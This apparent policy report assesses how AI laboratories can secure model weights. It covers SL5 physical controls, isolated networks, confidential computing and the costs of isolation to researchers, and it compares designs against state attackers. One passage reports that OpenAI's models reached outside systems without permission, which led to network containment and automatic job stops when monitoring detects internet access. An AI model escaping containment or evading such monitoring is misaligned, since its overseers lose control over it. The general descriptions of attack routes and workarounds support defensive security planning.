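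| Measure | What the SL5 draft requires | Attack it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Outer layers | Fences, building entry checks and controlled areas around the Red Zone | An intruder reaching the wall unnoticed |
| Continuous enclosure | Walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, including around pipes and ducts; no windows unless safety codes demand them | Breaking in through a ceiling or duct, or reading a screen from outside |
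| Sound insulation | Walls that make speech unintelligible from outside | Listening to conversations |
| Interlocked doors | A small lobby with two sets of doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person | Following an employee in, or using a borrowed badge |
| Alarms | Sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside, with guards arriving within 5 or 15 minutes | Working undisturbed in an empty room |
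| Electromagnetic shielding | Radio shielding, conditioned power and shielded racks for machines that process protected models | Recovering data from radio emissions or power use |
| No wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Wired equipment only, with wireless parts removed or disabled | Hidden transmitters and hijacked cameras |
| Protected cabling | Hardened, alarmed conduit for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone | Tapping a cable between buildings |
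| Two people present | At least two authorised people in the zone at all times | One recruited employee tampering with a machine |

Several of these attacks have happened elsewhere. RAND's catalogue includes a 2007 raid on a Chicago data centre by masked thieves and a 2021 hack that exposed 150,000 security cameras in places such as Tesla factories and jails.

Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the material is locked in approved safes whenever the room is empty, and 5 minutes if it is left in the open. A laboratory would need the 5-minute deadline, because a server running a model keeps the weights in memory day and night. One of the key-extraction attacks on server memory takes only three minutes, so the outer layers have to detect intruders before they reach the racks.

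Shielding is needed because electronic circuits give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with the data they process. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and prevention of such leaks. As with radio channels created by malware, the main danger is to encryption keys. The shielded racks must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Cooling air still has to get in, usually through a metal honeycomb with cells too narrow for these radio waves to pass through. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether laboratories need the full 100 decibels.

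A laboratory may not need every measure. Thiergart and colleagues would choose which ones to use according to whether the main worry is theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and theft of research secrets. For example, sound insulation does little to protect weights but matters more for research secrets, which RAND warns can leak through conversations and visible screens.

The rule that only weight custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort looks unworkable as written, because every terminal on the isolated network has to be in a Red Zone. The illustrative laboratory has 300 researchers and five custodians, so the five would have to escort the other 295 all day. The laboratory would need a lower entry requirement for terminal rooms than for the rooms that hold the weights.

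### RAND's requirements at the top two levels

At SL4, RAND asks for machines that are physically separate from everything else and away from windows, thin walls and untrusted devices, but it does not ask for a SCIF. The protected area can be a single server or a whole data centre. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide this isolation, since the laboratory needs at least a room of its own.

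| | SL4 | What SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Separate machines with a few managed connections | A completely isolated network, or specialised devices that cannot output the weights |
| Outgoing data | A hardware limit on all connections together, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year | On the isolated network, no more than 50 gigabytes a month by any route, including drives and paper |
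| Entry | Guards and electronic systems that stop even two people from entering without further approval | Several armed guards at all times, and nobody works on the system alone |
| Equipment | No phones or laptops nearby; staff remove or block unneeded cameras, wireless parts and USB ports | Frequent inspections, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables |
| Emissions | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks | Protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret/SCI, the information that SCIFs hold |

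At SL5 a laboratory could use the SCIF specifications as a guide, but RAND says government accreditation is unnecessary.

The figures for outgoing data need adjusting to the size of the model. For the illustrative laboratory's 1-terabyte model, 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, averaging about 13 kilobits per second. The SL5 allowance is 50 gigabytes a month, enough to transfer the whole model out in 20 months. SL5 includes all the SL4 controls, so network connections would still have to meet the stricter 5% limit, and the larger allowance would matter mainly for discs and documents. RAND expects such transfers to be rare and wants several people to approve each one. It also limits each storage device to a hundredth of the size of the weights, which is 10 gigabytes for this model, so a DVD would be allowed but a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc would not.

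A laboratory can isolate some of its work long before SL5. One of RAND's options at SL3 is a room where up to 50 people can run any code on the weights, using machines with no outside connections. Guards keep electronic devices from entering or leaving the room. This arrangement relies on people being unable to carry much data out in their heads or on paper.

### The case for building now

The argument for SCIF-like facilities has four premises:

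1. The most capable states will mount top-priority operations against the most valuable weights.
2. A laboratory cannot secure a connected system against such an operation.
3. Anyone who can touch the machines can defeat the protections built into current chips.
4. Suitable buildings take years to construct, so the laboratory has to start before it needs them.

If only the first two premises are true, the laboratory needs an isolated network, which could be in an ordinary locked data centre. The third premise is the reason for the guards, shielding and inspections.

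### Which models would attract a top-priority operation

An OC5 operation can cost $1 billion. With that money, a state with enough chips and engineers could have trained a dozen models at GPT-4's reported price. Theft makes more sense for a state that lacks the chips or the know-how, or that cannot wait. Stealing a model may also cost far less than $1 billion if the laboratory is poorly defended.

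Thiergart and colleagues are concerned with later models. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and argue that states would have strong reasons to steal such a system or stop a rival from having it. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a state might plant a backdoor in an American model for use in wartime, which it could not do by training its own model.

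The first premise is therefore plausible for a few models at a time. Most of what a laboratory produces, including older models and small experimental ones, would not justify a state's best operation, so a laboratory that put everything in a SCIF would waste most of the money.

### How far the argument against connected systems goes

RAND believes that defending an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state is not currently feasible "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". Summaries often leave out that qualification. SecurityWeek quotes a starker statement from RAND, that protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers "is currently not feasible". The qualified version leaves open the possibility that purpose-built equipment could work, and RAND recommends developing some.

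The intrusions through firewalls and VPN gateways in 2025 and 2026 support the qualified claim. But some experts told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. If they are right, a SCIF would not stop such an operation from stealing the weights either, though it could make the theft slower and easier to notice.

Once isolation stops a state from reaching the weights over the internet, the state has to recruit an employee, tamper with a component or break in. All three involve physical access to the building or its equipment.

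### Limits of confidential computing on accelerators

Confidential computing might let a laboratory rely on the chip to protect the weights, whoever runs the building. Nearly all the experts RAND consulted supported it as the next big step in protecting weights. In the version RAND recommends:

1. The laboratory encrypts the weights with a key that a protected area of the hardware has generated and never releases.
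2. The hardware attests to its identity and to the software it is running.
3. The protected area decrypts the weights and runs only code that the laboratory has audited and signed.
4. That code outputs the model's answers and nothing else.

Anthropic has published design principles for services of this kind, which can protect the customers' questions and answers, the model itself, or both.

Current accelerators fall short of RAND's version, which calls for the protected area to withstand physical attack. In 2024, RAND found that existing implementations on graphics processors did not. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues reported that commercial makers still excluded physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, code checking and memory isolation both depend on the host server's main processor, so an attack like TEE.fail on the host could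 also undermine the accelerator's protection.

An accelerator is harder to open than a server because its main memory is in the same package as the processor. An attacker cannot simply fit a circuit board between the two, as they could with a server's memory modules. If the laboratory accepts only its own listed machines, an attacker has to tamper with one of those, which the guards, locked doors and inspections are meant to prevent.

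The third premise therefore holds for chips on sale now, although an attack still takes skill and time with physical access to the machine. Chips and buildings also protect against different people. Confidential computing can stop an administrator who has every password but no tools for a physical attack. Guards can stop a stranger who brings those tools, but not a hacker who is already inside the network. Better chips would weaken the case for a SCIF-like building, especially for data centres that only run finished models, but a laboratory that wants SL5 by the end of the decade cannot count on having them.

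### How long the construction takes

The SL5 task force, whose target is 2028 or 2029, also wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is enough time to change access rules and reassign staff, but not to shield a data centre. Thiergart and colleagues say designers should, as far as possible, build TEMPEST protection into the structure from the start. SecurityWeek reported RAND's 2024 view that some of the necessary measures could take five years, which would also mean 2029.

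Meanwhile, the companies that run AI data centres raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the American think tank IAPS. IAPS says these sites are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. If a large site is built without room for shielding or separate zones, a laboratory may later have to convert it or do without it.

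The fourth premise is weaker for sites that only run models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that such sites can be built to SL5 today with proven technology. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a state's top-priority operations. Both can be true, because a facility that can be built today may not exist yet, and because running a model needs a smaller and more predictable system than training one. The need to start early is clearest for training sites.

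### Cost at the scale of a data centre

A SCIF for documents can be one room, but the weights of a model in training are spread across thousands of accelerators. Each server that runs the model for users needs access to the weights too, so the protected space grows with the computing power.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure combines security with the rest of the project, so it does not show the extra cost over an ordinary data centre. The industry could afford it, given planned investment of hundreds of billions a year. A single company might still hesitate, because it would fall behind any competitor that spent the same money on more accelerators, and Nevo gives this as a reason for government funding. To limit the risk, Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale sites would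 follow, which the government would own and operate with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. A pilot could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training.

Some of the money might buy the wrong protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the way training clusters work and finds that the standards were not designed for AI training. Most traffic in a cluster moves between accelerators, where there are no inspection points. Each server also has a small management computer that lets administrators control it remotely, and an intruder in the management system could spread across the cluster even if the facility had shielded walls.

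The same analysis supports part of the case for shielding, since it found that data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified sites. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting an existing catalogue of controls to AI. Thiergart and colleagues do this with NIST's catalogue and accept that Directive 705 may need updating for AI data centres.

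Nevo answers the broader complaint that security slows research down by arguing that the country should develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. This is persuasive for cheap steps, such as feasibility studies and choosing sites with room for separate zones. It is less persuasive for a finished training centre, because someone has to pay for the shielding even if the laboratory never needs it.

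### Links between sites and private vetting

Hardened conduit with alarms can protect a cable between neighbouring buildings, but not one between cities. Long links have to rely on encryption, which may not stop a state attacker. Government contractors can obtain encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the SL5 draft requires, and the draft suggests using them if the government cooperates.

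Directive 705 also assumes that the people inside have government clearances, which private vetting cannot match. In the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the building, and the company may be losing money every week it stays closed. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

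Government approval doesn't guarantee security either. The CIA lost hacking tools from its DevLAN network even though the network had passed certification, and Jack Teixeira had a valid clearance when he leaked classified documents. A laboratory would still benefit from government help with vetting. Nevo cites the nuclear industry's rules as a precedent for changing employment law to allow closer screening.

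### Weights that also serve customers

Customers reach most commercial models over the internet, but the SL5 Network has no components that the public can reach. A laboratory could keep its best model for internal research and sell access to a weaker one. If it wants to sell access to its best model, it needs another way to protect the copies that serve customers.

RAND proposed a device, based on the hardware security module, that would keep the weights in a tamper-proof case. It would answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no function for exporting the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than the other approaches it described, and compared it with the devices that protect the most important keys on the internet. As of 2024, RAND knew of no existing version. Designers would have to work out how thousands of the devices could work together quickly, and how to stop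 an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the answers.

The design in RAND's 2026 report divides the data centre into separate parts, uses data diodes, and relies on mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended. It allows only limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that changes its software every week and serves millions of people would find it hard to use.

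### Rivals who catch up without stealing

A SCIF cannot stop a rival from developing an equally good model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", doubt that governments can keep powerful models from spreading, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They would put more effort into making society resilient to misuse.

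Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite figures on algorithmic progress that support part of this argument. If better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, a rival can match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power. A facility that takes four years to build will therefore be of little use for protecting the models that exist when work on it begins.

A SCIF-like facility could still protect the lead of the models that exist when it opens. A six-month lead may be worth a great deal if the model can do AI research, because the laboratory can use it to develop the next one. The laboratory also needs protection against sabotage, however much progress the rival makes on its own. But the objection weakens the case for guarding only the weights, since a state that steals the training methods can keep up without stealing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues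 say that protecting those methods against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and separate supply chains, with major costs to the organisation.

### What governments have done

The US government has mostly worked on standards, mainly for systems it uses itself. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, required the Defense Department to write a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI it acquires. A company that sells to the department may have to meet those standards, but the act does not require it to build an SL5 facility for its commercial models.

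NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, covers AI data centres more generally. It identifies threats and security gaps by comparing these sites with the scientific supercomputers from which their architecture developed, and gives basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the draft concentrates on access, management, computation and data storage. The draft therefore does not replace the construction rules in Directive 705. Wiley suggests that companies use the comment period to make sure the final version is flexible enough.

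These measures fall far short of Nevo's proposal, even with the help on vetting mentioned in the June 2026 memorandum. Nevo proposes that the Defense or Energy Department first fund pilots and then lead the construction of full-scale facilities.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

A commercial laboratory's weights have already run on a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the company's agreement to work with Microsoft to install an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the supercomputer.

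The weights arrived in May 2025, about four months after the agreement became public. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026, quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong) reports that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought them in locked metal briefcases. Delivering the weights in person avoided exposing them on a long network link, though it is not public whether OpenAI had encrypted them or how it handled the keys.

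Scientists at first used the model for many kinds of research. Venado then moved to a classified network so they could use it for nuclear weapons work. Keating dates the move to August, while NNSA (2025), the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, said on 28 August that it had happened earlier in the year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3 and described Venado as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world.

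Demand was overwhelming, according to Keating's report, but the move also cut off some scientific projects. That was a major reason for planning two new machines, one for weapons research and one for less classified work. A laboratory that isolates its only cluster should expect a similar conflict.

The Los Alamos deployment is good evidence that a frontier model can be useful on an isolated network, and that moving one into an existing secure site need not take years. It is weaker evidence about protecting weights, because the scientists were running a finished model, which avoids the harder problems of training one. The classified network also exists mainly to protect nuclear secrets. OpenAI was also offering o3 to the public from commercial data centres, so a state that wanted the weights could have attacked one of those copies instead.

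## What frontier laboratories have built and what it costs their researchers

OpenAI's weights run on a classified government network at Los Alamos. The frontier laboratories' own research networks are less isolated. Public information about them comes mostly from company statements and from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the supercomputers the company was using to develop its models. They ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and staff reached them through a VPN. Microsoft's Entra ID authenticated users and monitored for unusual logins.

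Researchers requested access to a resource through a service called AccessManager, which sent each request to the approvers for that resource. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person, and access to sensitive resources expired after a set period unless the researcher renewed it. Changes to infrastructure code also needed several approvals. The network blocked all outgoing traffic from jobs except to listed internet destinations.

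The approvals and expiring permissions are zero-trust measures, while the list of allowed destinations is a boundary. Because that boundary had openings to the internet, the design was looser than an isolated network with zero-trust checks inside it. The list also limits where data can go but not how much. If it included a cloud storage service, a thief with an account on that service could perhaps have sent the weights there at full speed. Linwei Ding's uploads at Google took a similar route. OpenAI said it had further controls to detect theft but withheld the details.

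If OpenAI still used Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, in the same way in 2025, the flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema found in it could have let an attacker impersonate OpenAI's administrators. OpenAI had hired a security consultancy to try to break into the research environment, but such a test would not normally cover Microsoft's own service.

### Offline unless someone approves a connection

OpenAI thought later models would need more protection than its 2024 design provided. A month before describing that design, the company published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which called for six additional measures, including stronger isolation of networks and of customers who share a cloud.

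By July 2025 OpenAI had moved closer to a walled enclave, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises their account that the company had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and required fingerprint scans at sensitive laboratories. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that internal systems stayed offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection, to keep the model weights from leaking. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the company also vetted staff more closely.

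These reports do not identify the air-gapped parts, so the weights may or may not have been in them. A journalist's source may also have used "air-gapped" to mean only a network with strict rules. OpenAI still used identity checks too, and in May 2025 it listed zero-trust architecture among its security measures in a document for governments that might host its data centres.

City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times its tighter security was not a response to a specific breach. OpenAI had suffered at least one breach, however. Fortune (2024) relays a New York Times report that an attacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and obtained details about its technology. An enclave around the model weights would not have kept the attacker out of those systems.

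### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI further isolated its research network in 2026, mainly to contain its own models after some of them reached outside systems without permission. The new controls also hinder thieves. OpenAI's August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says the controls were designed so that taking over one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights.

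In October, OpenAI ended live internet access for all training of its most advanced models. The models now search a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some outside links remain because tests cannot run without them and staff need them to watch the tests. Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations in the same month.

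OpenAI repeated the rule in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese report on that post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that software automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

This is the closest that any large laboratory's published rules have come to the outer layer of the *SL5 Standard*, but they match it only in part. An intruder who takes over a training job loses the easiest way to send data out, but one who takes over a researcher's laptop may still be able to use whatever connection the researcher uses. OpenAI has not explained how staff now reach the training systems. A stored copy of the web can also contain pages that an attacker planted before OpenAI copied them.

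### Meta's isolated cluster

Isolation at this scale predates the current concern about state attackers. In January 2022 Meta announced the AI Research SuperCluster, which started with 6,080 accelerators. The cluster had no direct inbound or outbound internet connection, and traffic could enter only from Meta's production data centres. Data stayed encrypted until just before training. Meta said these measures were meant to protect the privacy of its users, whose posts and pictures it wanted to train on.

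The design shows that a company can run a large research cluster inside a walled enclave if it plans to from the start. The enclave's main connection was to the data centres that ran Facebook and Instagram, so an attacker inside those data centres would have had only one more boundary to cross to reach the cluster.

A walled enclave also cannot protect model weights once they leave it. In early 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA models to outside researchers who had applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download.

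### What the laboratories promise

Companies' published policies describe the protection they intend to have, and they do so in different ways.

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it committed to protecting its weights against criminal gangs, corporate spies, most insiders, and states' broad, untargeted campaigns. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, sophisticated insiders, and insiders recruited by a state. This commitment is close to RAND's SL3 and leaves out most of what RAND's two highest categories of attacker would do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible as an example of something one company could not achieve by itself.

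Google DeepMind ties RAND's levels to what a model can do. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are not evidence of the level Google has reached. They also leave little time to build the recommended security if a model gains the relevant ability sooner than expected.

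OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, promises encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs, building inspections, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and default restrictions on outgoing traffic. It also cites certification under ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. The framework does not name the attackers these controls should stop. An auditor can confirm that the company encrypts its weights, but cannot tell from the list whether the controls together would withstand an attack by a state.

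OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, requires safeguards during development, not only at release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level in a dangerous capability. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cyberattacks. It therefore slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

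None of these documents commits a laboratory to stopping a top-priority operation by a leading state, so a laboratory could keep every commitment in them and still lose its weights to such an operation.

### Outside estimates of where they stand

The best-known estimate of frontier laboratories' security levels comes from Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 task force with Phil Reiner and spoke to many of the companies. In a talk on 30 May 2025 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she put most of the laboratories between completing SL2 and reaching SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that no company had published its level. She also said that some researchers still kept model weights on their own laptops, a practice she expected the laboratories to end.

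*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report calling for a secure government-backed programme, says that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. It draws on a year of research, but the claim supports the programme the report proposes. The claim also does not establish what an intruder could take, because "penetrated" covers both a recruited employee who can read documents and one who can copy weights.

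Both estimates are more than a year old and predate OpenAI's move to offline training. The company's August 2026 post is more recent and first-hand, but it uses OpenAI's own standard instead of RAND's. A "significant number" of Astra workloads did not yet meet the new security requirements, and OpenAI kept them paused until it could move them.

### What the rebuilding cost OpenAI

In the August post, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It first stopped any run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. Safety research moved to the new environments first, so other teams waited longer. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models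 it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run.

Constantin reports a second pause of 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. If both pauses stopped the same work, that work lost 25 days, or about 7% of a year's training time.

That figure is a poor guide to the burden of isolation in normal operation. OpenAI used the August pause to expand its monitoring and test its defences as well as to change the network, and the largest run was also on hold pending evidence about the model's behaviour. The only ongoing overhead reported in the post is about 20% extra computing on the model use that OpenAI monitors. This computing is for the monitoring itself, which would be needed on an open network too. OpenAI gave no figure for money or staff time.

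Much of the delay came from changing a system while people were using it. Each job had been built on its own assumptions about what it could reach, and engineers found out which assumptions mattered by moving the job. A laboratory that builds a new cluster without internet access avoids most of this delay, because nobody has yet written code that depends on a connection.

### Waiting for software

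One daily burden on researchers is waiting for Python packages that they cannot install themselves. Suppose each of the illustrative laboratory's 300 researchers needs one new package a month and loses half a working day while staff import it. The laboratory loses 150 researcher-days a month, the work of about seven people. If each import takes two full days of a researcher's time, the loss rises to 600 researcher-days, the work of nearly 29 people. The boundary may be equally secure in both cases. The length of the wait depends on how many people the laboratory employs to run the import station and how much of their work it automates.

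The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has designed isolated environments for research on sensitive data since the late 2010s. It calls them Data Safe Havens and sorts projects into five tiers by how much harm a leak would do. In the middle tier, researchers have no internet access but can freely install packages from internal copies of the main Python and R collections. In the tier above, they can install only packages on an approved list, and they face tighter rules about which devices and rooms they may use. The institute wanted to restrict each project no more than its data required, partly because frustrated researchers look for ways around controls they think are too strict.

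The same division would suit the illustrative laboratory. Its outer network could hold a full internal copy of the package collections, updated daily, while the machines that read the weights accept only approved and signed software. The Turing's experience suggests this design is workable, but that experience comes from projects that mostly analyse existing datasets. Teams that train frontier models change their software more often and need it to run on thousands of accelerators, so the approved list would probably hinder them more.

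Some tools stop working altogether. Commercial coding assistants run on their makers' servers, experiment trackers send results to a website, and researchers normally search online for strange error messages. An AI laboratory is better placed than a hospital or a ministry to replace the coding assistants, since it can run its own model inside the enclave. It could also give staff a stored copy of the web like the one OpenAI uses in training. Staff could find answers there to most questions about established software, but to few about newly reported bugs.

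### Debugging without a command line

When a job fails on an ordinary cluster, the researcher logs in to the machine, looks at what is in memory, changes a line of code and tries again. The *SL5 Standard* bans this way of debugging on the machines that hold the weights. The researcher has to guess at the fault, add more logging, have the new version tested and signed, and submit it again.

A researcher who needs ten five-minute attempts to fix a bug finishes in under an hour. If testing and signing add two hours to every attempt, the same fix takes more than 20 hours, or about two and a half working days. Meanwhile, the accelerators reserved for the job may sit idle, and at the scale of a frontier training run they cost far more than the researcher.

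Researchers can do much of this work outside the enclave on a stand-in, a model with the same structure but random weights. The random weights would be useless to a thief, although the structure may itself be a research secret. A stand-in reveals crashes, memory shortages and communication failures between machines, but it cannot reproduce faults that appear only in a trained model, such as a sudden drop in accuracy late in a run. Those are often the faults researchers most need to inspect.

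### Remote work, compartments and hiring

In 2024 OpenAI's researchers could reach the clusters through a VPN, which allowed them to work from home. Under the *SL5 Standard* they would need a terminal in a protected office. An engineer who now restarts a failed run from home at night would have to go to the office, or the laboratory would have to pay for a night shift.

Putting the protected offices next to the data centre would avoid long encrypted links, but data centres are often in remote places with cheap land and power. Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert. She also considers American security clearances too slow for the industry, and notes that a very large share of its technical staff are not US citizens, some of whom the companies could not replace. A laboratory that admitted only cleared citizens to its enclave might lose people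 whose knowledge would be as valuable to a rival as a stolen document.

Thiergart expected that dividing information as strictly as American intelligence programmes do would reduce productivity too much to be practical. OpenAI has tried a milder version called "tenting", in which staff could discuss a project such as the o1 model only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. SiliconANGLE reports that this slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One person told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that OpenAI later began giving people access to the specific things they needed.

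This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits the way access systems usually develop. Broad compartments are quick to set up but block a lot of harmless work. Narrower ones need someone to decide who should see each item and to update those decisions as projects change. Tenting also weakens security in one respect, because fewer people look at each piece of code and a saboteur's change may go unnoticed for longer.

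### How researchers get around the controls

A researcher who misses a deadline because of a security rule suffers the consequences personally, while the rule's benefit goes to the company and is invisible on most days. Some people will therefore break the rule, usually without intending to steal anything. This may be how the weights Thiergart mentioned ended up on researchers' laptops, since a local copy avoids a wait for the cluster. Sharing administrator passwords on the CIA's DevLAN probably saved time too.

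Workarounds damage different parts of a boundary. Suppose a researcher in the illustrative laboratory tires of the import queue and writes a small program that carries web traffic inside the connection to the job gateway. The firewall lets the traffic through because its address and port are permitted. Anyone who finds the tunnel can use it, including an intruder on the researcher's laptop, although a hardware egress cap would still slow the theft of the weights. Another researcher might copy a checkpoint to a portable drive to study it at a desk with better tools, and a third might photograph a screen of code to ask a friend about it.

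Even if such acts are rare, they can expose the enclave. If each of the 300 researchers has a 1% chance of opening a tunnel in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%. A state attacker who has already reached the outer network can look for that tunnel instead of building one.

Zero-trust controls also lead to workarounds. People who cannot find the narrow permission they need tend to ask for a broad one. By 2024, OpenAI had enough trouble with this that it used GPT-4 to suggest more specific roles, which humans then checked. Expiring permissions also add work for approvers. If each of the 300 researchers holds five permissions that lapse after 30 days, approvers face 1,500 renewals a month, or about 70 each working day. If the permissions lapse weekly, they face 300 each working day. Approvers who see the same names every week will soon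 stop reading the requests, so they are unlikely to notice one from a thief.

Official exceptions are safer than secret ones because the laboratory knows where they are. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions were in some cases vital to research, but that other controls had to make up for them. The links that its tests still need in 2026 are such exceptions. The illustrative laboratory could give each exception an owner and an expiry date, as Google did, and publish how long imports and approvals take. It could also let researchers report a workaround without punishment if they do so before someone else finds it. If the security team received ten reports of tunnels to the same package site, it would know which package to import next.

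## How each design fares against a state attacker

A state attacker will look for a researcher's secret tunnel only if there is no easier way in. The likely routes require different things of the attacker, and a design that blocks one may do little against another.

### Seven routes into three laboratories

Suppose the illustrative laboratory can choose among three designs, each with the same 300 researchers and the same 1-terabyte model:

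- The walled version keeps the weights in a Weight Enclave inside an air-gapped outer network. It has guarded rooms, an import station and an outgoing cap of 100 kilobits per second. Once inside, anyone with a login can read any file and run any program, much as on the CIA's DevLAN.
- In the zero-trust version, researchers reach the cluster from internet-connected laptops, and a policy engine applies the six rules given earlier. The checkpoint storage also checks the identity of each job. The cluster is in an ordinary locked data centre, and there is no cap.
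- The combined version has the isolated network, the guarded rooms and the cap, with zero-trust checks running inside. The weights have their own identity provider, and the storage system itself verifies two people's signatures before it releases a copy.

| Route | Walled enclave only | Zero trust only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phished researcher | Stops: her laptop has no route to the isolated network. Slows: the attacker must infect a drive that someone carries in. Fails: nothing protects email and notes on the laptop. | Stops: her security key defeats a fake login page, and rule 5 blocks a direct copy. Slows: sessions expire quickly. Fails: malware on her own laptop passes the device checks, reads code and launches jobs. | Stops: her laptop has no route in. Slows: malware on a drive also needs an identity that the storage accepts. Fails: email and notes are still exposed. |
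| Flaw in a boundary device | Stops: nobody on the internet can reach the device. Slows: the cap delays an attacker in the outer network for months. Fails: nothing behind a broken inner boundary makes further checks. | Stops: the storage system's own check, if it runs on different software. Slows: the attacker has to avoid monitoring. Fails: the gateway faces the internet, and no cap limits a theft. | Stops: nobody on the internet can reach the device, and the storage makes its own checks. Slows: the cap. Fails: the flawed device itself. |
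| Forged identity | Stops: a forged token is useless from outside. Slows: the cap. Fails: one false login at a terminal opens every file. | Stops: nothing, if one provider vouches for users, laptops and approvals. Slows: a database of issued tokens, which the attacker must also alter. Fails: every rule that relies on the provider. | Stops: the storage requires two signatures that the main provider cannot make. Slows: the cap. Fails: code and documents on the outer network. |
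| Recruited insider | Stops: nothing, once he has logged in. Slows: the cap and searches at the exit. Fails: his login opens everything. | Stops: the second approval, if the approver is careful. Slows: access limits by project. Fails: he can leak whatever his job lets him read. | Stops: a careful custodian. Slows: the cap, searches and access limits. Fails: he can carry research secrets out in his head. |
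| Poisoned software package | Stops: scanners catch known malware. Slows: the package cannot contact its makers. Fails: new malware can read or corrupt anything. | Stops: the storage refuses jobs without the right identity. Slows: code review. Fails: inside an approved job, the package can send weights to the internet. | Stops: only signed code runs near the weights. Slows: the air gap and the cap. Fails: if reviewers sign the package, it can read weights or sabotage training. |
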